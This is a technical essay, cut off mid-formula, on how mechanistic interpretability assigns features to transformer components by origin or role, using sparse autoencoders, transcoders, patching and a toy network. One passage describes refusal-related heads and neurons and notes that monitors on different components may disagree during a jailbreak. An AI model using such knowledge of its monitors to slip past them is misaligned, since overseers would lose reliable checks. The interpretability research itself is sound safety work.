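# Attributing neural network features to components: by causal origin or by functional role

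## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal values a trained neural network computes and how these lead to its output. Researchers look for *features*, internal variables that track something, such as the size of a number or the harmfulness of a request. They also look for the *components* that do the computing, and they regularly say that a certain feature belongs to a certain component. They use more than one rule to decide this, and different rules often assign the same feature to different components.

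Addition in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, shows the problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave the model sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99, of which it gets 80.5% right, and traced how it arrives at the answer. GPT-J represents a number as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so that the last digit, for instance, has a circle of its own. At first a and b each sit on their own word in the prompt. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves them to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them there into a new helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the right answer. (Attention heads and MLP layers are the two main kinds of component;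 more on them below.)

The feature a + b can be attributed by origin or by role. Attribution by origin credits it to layers 14 to 18, which compute it. Attribution by role credits it to the components that use it, in this case layers 19 to 27, which turn it into an answer. Attribution by role can also mean describing the feature by what it does. The heads arguably deserve some credit too, at least for a and b, because the last position would not have these numbers to add without them, even though the heads computed neither.

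A component can also read one feature and be the origin of another. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". From about layer 4, the target length is represented at the "-word" that follows the number. At layer 18, three attention heads, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, read it from there while the model is writing. One head's output is largest early in the sentence, another's grows from the middle, the third's peaks at the end, and their combined output is highest just before the target. These heads read the target length, which comes from earlier components, but they seem to be the origin of the feature for the number of words still to go.

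### The residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then contains an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these reads the stream and adds its own output to it. After $\ell$ layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the stream is

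$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream between the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each module. For a fixed input, most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, and what remains is a single scaling factor that reweights the contributions. So the sum stays a sum.

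Attribution by origin is feasible because the stream is a sum of component outputs, so one can measure how much of each output lies along a given direction. The sum also causes a problem, because whatever a component writes stays in the stream until a later component writes the opposite. A feature from layer 5 may be just as easy to find at layer 20. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it.

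Because every output stays available, any component can affect any later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A *circuit* is a sparse part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads and whole MLP layers, but some researchers use single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The choice matters here because researchers can only attribute a feature to something they have chosen as a node.

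### Attention heads and MLP layers

An attention module consists of many heads working in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes.

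An MLP has no access to other positions. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ applied to each entry separately. Those entries are the neurons. Row $j$ of $W_1$ fixes what neuron $j$ responds to, and column $j$ of $W_2$ is the vector that it adds to the stream when active. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, use this to write the MLP's output as a sum over its neurons, each one an activation times a column. So even a single neuron has two descriptions in its weights, a direction it reads and a direction it writes, and nothing in the architecture makes the two agree.

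Only attention heads move information between token positions, which rules out some attributions. If an MLP at the last position depends on a word ten tokens back, a head must have brought the information over. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the current position, where an MLP combines them into a stronger feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Attribution by origin would credit the combined feature largely to the MLP, though the MLP could not have produced it from that position's token alone.

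### Sparse autoencoders

Features are hard to find by looking at neurons one at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The most common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller kind of network that tries to undo this. Its *encoder* takes an activation vector $a$ and produces a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its *decoder* multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed direction and adds everything up, so that

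$$a \approx Dz + b.$$

In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the columns of $D$ are the candidate feature directions, and there are many more of them than $a$ has dimensions. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding $a$ accurately and for keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature: the encoder determines when it is active, and the decoder gives its direction. (A transcoder, a close relative, predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one vector.)

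The rebuilt activations are far from perfect copies of the real ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with those rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A more basic difficulty for attribution is that an SAE trained on the residual stream receives only the sum of what all the components so far have written, so its features aren't tied to particular components. The encoder is also part of the SAE, not the model. It shows that a feature is present, but not which component wrote it or which later components read it.

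### Ablation and activation patching

Most of that work uses two kinds of experiment. One is *ablation*, which replaces a component's output, or a feature's value, with zero or another baseline such as its average, and measures what changes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used ablation to study 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, which appear to do addition for plain sums and also for hours, months and weekdays. One run set those 28 neurons to zero to test whether the model needs them. Another set every other neuron in that MLP to zero to test whether the layer can do without the rest.

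*Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the one it has on another input. One needs a clean prompt $x$, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$, on which it does not. The experimenter runs the model on $\tilde{x}$, inserts the values that some set of internal states $S$ had on $x$, and records how much of the behaviour comes back. With $m$ as the measure of behaviour, Zhao gives the score as

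$$\Delta_S = m\big(F(\tilde{x};\, r_S \leftarrow r_S(x))\big) - m\big(F(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $F$ is the model and $r_S$ the values at $S$. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a fraction, usually somewhere between 0 (no effect) and 1 (full recovery).

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix this way. They ran GPT-J on a sum with its first number changed, inserted the state that the original number would have produced, and measured how much the logit (the raw score the model gives a candidate next token) rose for the original sum's answer. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, the real state raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A state rebuilt from the fitted helix alone raised it by 7.21, so the helix seems to carry most of what the model uses for addition.

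Patching a component's output normally measures its total effect, which includes everything later components do in response. A variant called path patching isolates the direct effect, the part that goes straight to the model's output. The two effects can differ a lot. In GPT-J, part of MLP 18's contribution comes through later layers such as MLP 19, and the rules of attribution differ in how they assign that part.

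### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers also disagree about what "feature" means. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which treats features as parts of the network, but they also wrote that some neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, but sometimes for neurons or directions inside the network.

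Philosophers commonly distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the internal thing that represents, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the two raise separate research questions. One can ask whether a model represents its user's mood at all, or which direction in which layer carries that information. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle. Philosophers have long disputed what gives a vehicle its content, and the main theories divide over whether its causes or its uses matter, much as the rules of attribution do.

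Definitions vary even among those who use "feature" for the vehicle rather than the content it carries. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of the network's activations, or of some transformed version of them, and leave it to experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything. Zhao defines it as a variable that can be computed from an activation, in the simplest case by projecting the residual stream onto a direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead defines a feature by its content, as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and uses a separate name for the vector that encodes it. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no satisfying formal definition yet.

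Barez and colleagues give the most demanding of these definitions. They define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts the concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. This seems right as a standard for good evidence, but it leaves unclear how to classify a direction that meets only one of the two conditions. A reader's comment under *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* suggests that the harder distinction to keep straight is between features found by methods that use local statistics and features found by methods that measure the effect on the whole computation. A standard SAE belongs in the first group because its training doesn't take into account what the model does next.

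### Describing what a component does

The same split appears when researchers describe components. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a description of a component's functional role can give the cause of its activation, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. To find causes, researchers collect the inputs that activate the component most strongly, trace its activation back to earlier parts of the network, or synthesise an input that maximises its activation. To find effects, they check which output words its vector makes more likely, or intervene on the component and observe the output. Covering both is good for a description but doesn't settle attribution, because a full account of a feature's causes and effects will include several components, and researchers still have to say which of them the feature belongs to.

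In practice someone usually has to choose, because the choice determines which part of the network to edit, remove or monitor. Chu and colleagues studied how language models refuse harmful requests and found three groups of components. To find *detection heads*, they compared prompts that differ in a single word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model, and selected heads that attend more to the harmful word. They identified *refusal heads* and *safety neurons* by their outputs, which are vectors that point along the average difference between the model's internal state when it refuses and when it helps. So they used a criterion about inputs for the first group and about outputs for the other two. Ablating detection heads weakened the refusal heads later in the network, and ablating safety neurons weakened them more.

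An engineer who wants to strengthen "the safety feature" of such a model could go to any of the three groups. Chu and colleagues tried each one by scaling up its output weights. Each group helped on its own, and all three together helped most. Across six models, the share of safe responses under an automated jailbreak attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. The choice of group matters more for monitoring. A monitor on the detection heads would respond to harmful words in the prompt, while one on the refusal heads would show whether the model is refusing, and the two would probably give different results during a successful jailbreak. The choice also matters for removal, because removing the component that writes a feature deprives every later component of it, whereas removing one component that reads the feature leaves it in place for the others.

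### The example network

Real models are too large for anyone to check an attribution rule by hand, so it helps to have a network in which every value is known. The following network has one token position and a residual stream with five coordinates. The input sets $x_1$ and $x_2$, each to 0 or 1. The other three, $d$, $e$ and $o$, start at 0, and $o$ is the output. Four components run in the order A, B, C, D, and each adds its result to one coordinate. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

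| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ to $d$ |
| B | $d$ | a copy of $d$ to $e$ |
| C | $e$ | $3e$ to $o$ |
| D | $d$, $e$ | $4\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(d - e - 0.5)$ to $o$ |

The feature to attribute is the value that A writes to $d$, which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. After B runs, both $d$ and $e$ carry this information. A, B and C roughly match the steps in the opening case. A computes the value, B moves it, and C turns it into output. D also reads the feature, but it writes only if $d$ exceeds $e$ by more than 0.5.

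On the input (1, 1), A writes 1 to $d$, B copies the 1 to $e$, and C writes 3 to $o$. D then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1 - 0.5) = 0$, so it adds nothing and the output is 3. On the other three inputs, $d$ and the output both stay at 0, and D again adds nothing.

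## Credit to the component that writes the feature

Attribution by origin credits the component that computes a feature. Researchers usually start by measuring how much each component writes to the feature, which is easier. In the example network, both approaches credit A if one looks only at coordinate $d$, because only A writes there. But B and C also write the AND of the two inputs to the stream, in other coordinates and at other magnitudes, though neither computes it.

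### Splitting a feature's value among its writers

Let $c_0$ be the embedding and $c_k$ the output of component $k$, so that the stream at some point is $h = \sum_k c_k$. For feature $i$, the encoder of an SAE has a direction $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$. It computes a pre-activation $p_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, and the feature is active if that number is high enough. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

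$$p_i = b_i + \sum_k w_i \cdot c_k.$$

The term $w_i \cdot c_k$ is component $k$'s direct contribution to the feature. One run of the model gives all of these terms, and they add up exactly.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call this direct feature attribution. They trained SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in an attention layer, so each feature's direction has one slice per head. A head's contribution is the dot product of its slice with its output. That output is a weighted average over positions, so with the attention weights held fixed, the contribution also splits by position. Their second score, which needs no input, is the length of a head's slice of the decoder direction divided by the sum of the lengths of all the slices. They used it to pick out the ten features most specific to each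 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

The example network shows how direct contributions can mislead. Suppose someone trains an SAE on its final stream. Over the four possible inputs, $d$, $e$ and $o$ always rise and fall together, so the SAE would probably represent all three with one feature whose direction has the entries 1, 1 and 3. If the encoder reads along the same direction, then on the input (1, 1) A contributes $1 \times 1$, B contributes $1 \times 1$ and C contributes $3 \times 3$. C therefore gets 9/11 of the credit, even though it only triples a number.

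Contributions also have signs, and in real models they cancel heavily. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and measured the input to its individual neurons. About a dozen upstream components supply 90% of a neuron's net input, but it takes many thousands to supply 90% of the total when signs are ignored. Oskin treats the contributions that cancel as maintenance of the residual stream and prefers the smaller count. This seems reasonable for finding the main writers, but the other contributions may still be large, since they only have to cancel each other.

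Some of the cancelling appears to serve as clean-up. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. An early head can then have a large positive contribution at the end of the network even though a later head has erased its output. The erasure shows up only in the later head's matching negative contribution.

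### Normalisation and constant terms

The formula is exact for an SAE that reads the stream directly. Components read the stream after layer normalisation, whose only nonlinear step is dividing by the stream's standard deviation. This divisor depends on the whole stream, so researchers usually freeze it at its value from the run.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters for the direct effects of attention heads on the output of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's contribution under a frozen divisor with the change from subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences, the average difference between the two was 49% of the size of a typical effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed linear map in place of normalisation, the difference fell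 to zero, with a slight loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning alone didn't help, since the difference was 58% in a model fine-tuned with normalisation left in.

Contributions calculated with a frozen divisor still correctly describe how a value arose in one particular run. It is a mistake to treat a head's contribution as a prediction of what would happen without that head.

We must also decide how to treat constants. The encoder's bias $b_i$ belongs to no component, and Kissane and colleagues leave it out of the split. The biases of attention and MLP layers add the same vector on every input, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) drops them because they carry no information about the input. One could also keep them and credit each component only with its deviation from its average output. This would also account for components that have no large bias but write nearly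 the same thing every time, which turn out to be a problem.

### Following a contribution back

A direct contribution shows which component wrote a feature, but not where that component's input came from. Kissane and colleagues trace further back by decomposing the attention head's input as well. With attention weights and normalisation frozen, each value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its source position, so they can split it into contributions from features there, split those into contributions from earlier components, and repeat. On the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", they start from a layer-3 feature active at "She" and trace it back to two features at the token "anda", one for names ending in those letters and another for "Amanda".

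This recursion stops at MLPs because they aren't linear. Chen and colleagues handle MLPs with a method called UNPACK, which also freezes how active each neuron was. It divides a neuron's credit among the components that wrote to its pre-activation, in proportion to what each wrote. It divides a head's credit into equal thirds for the components behind its queries, keys and values. The equal split is a convention, though the results were stable when Chen and colleagues varied the weights and other settings.

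Cancellation is more harmful here than in the direct version. If two components write 10 and −9 to a neuron, the net is 1, so their proportional shares are 10 and −9. A small amount of credit becomes a large amount, and a few more such steps would make the scores meaningless. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example it divides by 15.2 instead of 1, which gives shares of about 0.66 and −0.59. The drawback is that the shares no longer add up to one.

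Chen and colleagues tested the method on a task in which GPT-2 Small finishes a short story about two people. If Alice and Bob go shopping and Bob then hands someone a drink, the right next word is "Alice", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier researchers had used path patching to find which heads feed into which others in this task. For three of those connections, UNPACK found the expected type of upstream head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. The ranking left out layer 0 because its components got high credit just as reliably on control prompts in which no name repeats. The heads known to matter in layers 2 to 6 turned up 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The layer-0 components therefore contribute to the value much as a bias does, but detecting this requires a second, matched prompt.

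Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, build the second prompt into the score. They run a model on two prompts with different answers, such as Paris and Rome, and work only with differences between the runs, so anything constant drops out. For a later head $j$, they take the two answer words on their own and compute how the head's key vector differs between them. They then map this difference back to a direction $g_j$ in the stream. The share of component $i$ in what the head reads is

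$$R_{i \to j} = \frac{\Delta o_i \cdot g_j}{\Delta r_j \cdot g_j},$$

where $\Delta o_i$ is the difference in the component's output and $\Delta r_j$ the difference in the whole stream at the head's layer. The same formula works for queries and values, and an MLP needs only one share per upstream component. The shares for each channel sum to one, although a single share can be negative or larger than one.

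Saurez and colleagues tested the shares as part of whole circuits. They measured the gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's, so a perfect score is 0. On the task with the two names, their circuits scored 0.06 in GPT-2 Small, while two gradient-based methods each scored 0.03. In Llama-3.2-1B, their circuits scored 0.02, and the gradient-based methods scored 0.02 and 0.01. These are good results for a method that needs no gradients and ignores normalisation and earlier token positions. They are weaker evidence about any individual share, because a circuit's score also depends on how the channels are weighted, and errors in single shares can average out.

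None of these recursions has a natural place to stop before the input. In the example network, credit for the 3 that C writes passes back to B, then to A, and then to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which get half each. Tracing all the way back leads to the words of the prompt for every feature, which is a correct account of its origin but doesn't answer the question of which component it belongs to. Attribution by origin therefore needs a rule for where along the path a feature begins.

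### Writing and computing

The rule has to separate components that compute a value from components that pass it on, and most of what components write seems to be passed on. In Oskin's model, three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear map of the layer's input.

A component *computes* a feature if the feature's value is a linear function of the component's output but not of its input. If the value is a linear function of both, the component *copies* the feature, perhaps at a different scale or in a different direction.

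The test uses linear functions because a component can't add information that its input lacked, only make existing information easier to use. Attention heads and MLPs both begin with a linear map of the stream, so the next component can directly use anything that is already a linear function of the stream. Anything else requires a nonlinear step, and the test credits the component that performs that step.

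In the example network, A passes because the value it writes is linear in its output but not in its input. To see that it isn't linear in the input, suppose $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ were equal to the value. The input (0, 0) requires $b = 0$, and then (1, 0) and (0, 1) require $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. The formula therefore gives 0 on (1, 1), where A writes 1. The results for all four components are as follows.

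| Component | Linear in its input? | Linear in its output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | computes |
| B | yes | yes | copies |
| C | yes | yes | copies, at three times the size |
| D | yes | no, the output is always 0 | neither |

Attribution by origin therefore gives A all of the credit, where the direct contributions to the SAE feature gave it 1/11.

Interpretability researchers often measure whether a feature is linear in a component's input by training a linear classifier and reporting its accuracy, but this can hide what the component contributes. A classifier would get 100% on A's input, because $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ is true exactly when both inputs are on, so by that standard A computes nothing. A better test is how closely a linear function can predict the feature's value, which is a matter of degree. With the four input combinations equally common, the best linear prediction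 is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.25$, which is off by 0.25 every time and explains two thirds of the variance, leaving the remaining third as A's contribution.

### Hard cases

Whether an attention head computes a feature or copies it depends on what counts as the head's input. The heads in GPT-J that bring $a$ and $b$ to the last position are surely better described as copying them, which means counting every position a head reads from as its input. If the input were only the stream at the last position, where neither number was available before, the heads would count as computing them. Heads can also compute features through their attention weights. Kissane and colleagues found features such as "'board' comes next", which is active on a token if an earlier occurrence of it was followed by "board". A head has to match the current token against earlier ones to get this value. The match is a product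 of a query and a key, so the value is probably not linear in the stream at any one position or in all of them together.

Credit is harder to assign when several layers build up a feature gradually. Suppose five layers each make $a + b$ a little more readable, raising the share of its variance that a linear prediction explains from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 98%. If "readable" means 85%, the fourth layer gets all the credit, and if it means 75%, the third does. Nothing about the network makes either threshold the right one. It makes more sense to credit each layer with the increase it brings. The feature then has no single origin, which seems right for a feature built up this way.

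The network might also compute the same feature twice. In the example, a component added after B could read $x_1$ and $x_2$ again and write their AND to a new coordinate. The stream already contains $d$ by then, so if the input is the whole stream, the new component counts as a copier even though it doesn't read $d$. Applying the test only to what a component reads fixes this for a single neuron, which reads one number, the dot product of its input weights with the stream. The fix usually fails for a whole MLP, because an MLP tends to have more neurons than the stream has dimensions and so reads every direction. In that case, only an experiment can show whether the second component is copying, for instance by removing the first copy and checking whether the second component still writes its own.

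Finally, the parts of a feature can come from several heads, which is why Kissane and colleagues trained on all of a layer's heads together. Suppose one head copies $x_1$ from an earlier word, another copies $x_2$, and the feature is their sum. Neither output alone determines the sum, which is a linear function of what the two heads read, so no component computes the feature. The addition takes place in the stream. Direct contributions are the better tool here because they credit each head with its part, but they can also spread the credit over many heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a version of GPT-2 with further training for sparse attention needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary model to cover 90% of the attribution between features. In one comparison, it needed five heads and the ordinary model needed more than forty.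 Some of the spread in ordinary models therefore seems to be avoidable.

### Where features first appear

The first layer at which an SAE feature is active does not reliably show where the network computes that feature, because the SAE's encoder has a nonlinear step of its own. In the example network, an SAE applied to the stream before A has run could contain the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is exactly the AND of the inputs. The feature would then appear in the SAE one step before the network computes it.

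In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. All layers therefore share the same list of features, which makes it possible to follow a single feature through the network. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied with the token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the stream preserves what components write.

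They measured this by treating a feature's activation as a distribution over layers and computing the variance of the layer number. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for a single feature was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. So most features are not tied to a particular layer. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's pooled variance. If this reflects where models compute things, then we can say which component computes a feature only for a given token, and statements like "layer 12 computes this feature" are averages at best.

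Features may also switch off so soon because a later component erases them, or because their directions drift from layer to layer until the encoder no longer detects them. Lawson and colleagues checked for drift with a tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's stream into the terms of the last layer. The pooled figure dropped to between 37% and 41% and the single-token figure rose, but the overall pattern remained. Their SAE also keeps only a fixed number of features per vector, 32 in the main runs, so a feature can drop out because others have grown.

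A crosscoder avoids the problem of following features in a different way. As Barez and colleagues describe it, its encoder reads all layers together and gives each feature one activation, with a separate decoder direction for every layer. That is convenient for a feature that persists, but a single activation doesn't tell one where the feature started. Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design and gave it up partly for this reason. (Cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, tie each feature to one layer by design.)

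In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ask which module a feature came from. They used separate SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they use the cosine similarity of decoder directions to find the closest feature in the stream before the layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output. Sometimes none of these is a match. A match only with the earlier stream suggests that the feature was already there. If a module matches as well, it probably processed the feature, and if only a module matches, the feature may be new.

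Laptev and colleagues then checked which of the matched features were active together with the target on texts from four datasets. In roughly the first six layers, many features had no active match. Features that came only from the MLP were more common in the middle of the network and peaked around layer 18, after which most features carried over from the previous layer. They also tested the matches causally, by subtracting a matched feature and checking whether the target switched off. This worked much better with the most similar direction than with a random pick from the top five. Removing one match had a smaller effect when other matches were also active, which suggests that many features have more than one source.

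Feature flow is a method for finding writers, however, and it can misidentify a copier as the origin. If one SAE feature just after B in the example network covers $d$ and $e$ equally, its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the direction A wrote and the direction B wrote. B would then count among the modules that processed the feature, although it only copied the feature to another coordinate. If $e$ had a separate feature, B would seem to have created it.

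Residualised sparse autoencoders, or ReSAEs, come closer to the test for computing. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map with a constant from an earlier layer's stream to a later one's, subtract the map's prediction, and train the later SAE on the remainder. They did this for layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. The subtraction removes whatever the later layer carried forward or copied linearly, leaving roughly what the layers in between computed.

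The ReSAEs reconstructed 78% to 86% of the stream's variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but they kept more of what the model uses. When Poduval and colleagues replaced several layers of Gemma-2-9B at once with reconstructed versions, prediction quality fell about half as much with ReSAEs as with ordinary SAEs. Their feature directions also overlapped modestly less, with an average similarity of 0.19 against 0.22 in the best case. However, ReSAEs were worse at removing a misleading cue without damaging the rest of a task.

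ReSAEs have two drawbacks for attribution. First, subtracting the predictable part can change what a feature means. In the example network, the best linear prediction of $d$ from the inputs leaves a remainder of +0.25 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and −0.25 on the other two. A ReSAE would correctly find something new after A and nothing new after B, but the new feature would represent "the inputs are equal" rather than "both inputs are on". Second, the linear map works on one token position at a time, so it can't predict what attention heads bring in from other positions. In GPT-J, the heads that carry $a$ and $b$ to the last position would look like the origin of both numbers.

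## How circuit-tracing methods assign a feature to a layer

Researchers who trace circuits rarely test separately for where a feature originates. They choose a set of units, such as transcoder features or neurons, and each unit already has a location in the network. Their choice of units therefore determines much of the attribution before they run a prompt.

### Per-layer transcoders

SAE features are awkward to trace through an MLP, because a typical feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the problem by imitating the MLP itself with a transcoder, a wider layer with few active units. In a basic version, with $x^\ell$ for what the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads and $y^\ell$ for what it adds to the stream, it computes

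$$a^\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell + b_{enc}^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell a^\ell + b_{dec}^\ell.$$

A transcoder is trained like an SAE, but with $y^\ell$ as the target. Each entry of $a^\ell$ is a feature with a read direction (a row of $W_{enc}^\ell$) and a write direction (a column of $W_{dec}^\ell$).

Methods that train one transcoder per MLP assign each feature to the layer whose MLP it helps to imitate. This is a loose form of attribution by origin, because a feature appears wherever an MLP writes it, whether the MLP computed it or only copied it. Suppose A, B, C and D in the example network are the MLPs of four successive layers. On the input (1, 1), per-layer transcoders would have one active feature at A, which writes 1 to $d$; one at B, which reads $d$ and writes 1 to $e$; one at C, which reads $e$ and writes 3 to $o$; and none at D. Only A's feature is new,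 but someone looking at these features would still have to work that out.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Real models contain many copies of this kind. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then scales the whole stream down, so an early layer's contribution weakens unless later layers write it again. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length 7 containing only Copenhagen features.

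To merge such chains, they used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Its features read the stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into 0. All layers train together on the loss

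$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first term penalises errors in the predicted MLP outputs. The second charges for every active feature, up to a maximum of $\lambda$ each, because tanh levels off at 1.

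A CLT can reproduce the whole example network with a single feature at A, which writes 1 to $d$ in A's layer, 1 to $e$ in B's and 3 to $o$ in C's. It could also learn the same three features as the per-layer transcoders, but the single-feature solution has a lower loss.

| On the input (1, 1) | Three features, at A, B and C | One feature at A |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty while tanh is nearly linear, in units of $\lambda c$ | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 9} \approx 3.3$ |
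| Penalty once tanh has levelled off, in units of $\lambda$ | 3 | 1 |
| Direct effect of A's feature on the output | 0 | 3 |

The CLT correctly places the single feature at A, as does the test for computing. The last row shows a drawback, because the CLT credits A with writing that other components do. In the network itself, A's value reaches the output only through B and C. The CLT therefore mixes attribution by origin with a claim about effects.

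The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with it and tested the result on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The model's top prediction stayed the same on half of them. Several groups have since built their own versions. According to an overview on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, the first open release used per-layer transcoders, so published graphs don't all assign features to layers by the same rule.

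### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how features lead to one output on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT's features. The replacement isn't exact, so they add the error, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, back as a constant at each layer and token position. The result has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt.

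The nodes of the graph are the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the missing parts (called *error nodes*) and the output logits. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

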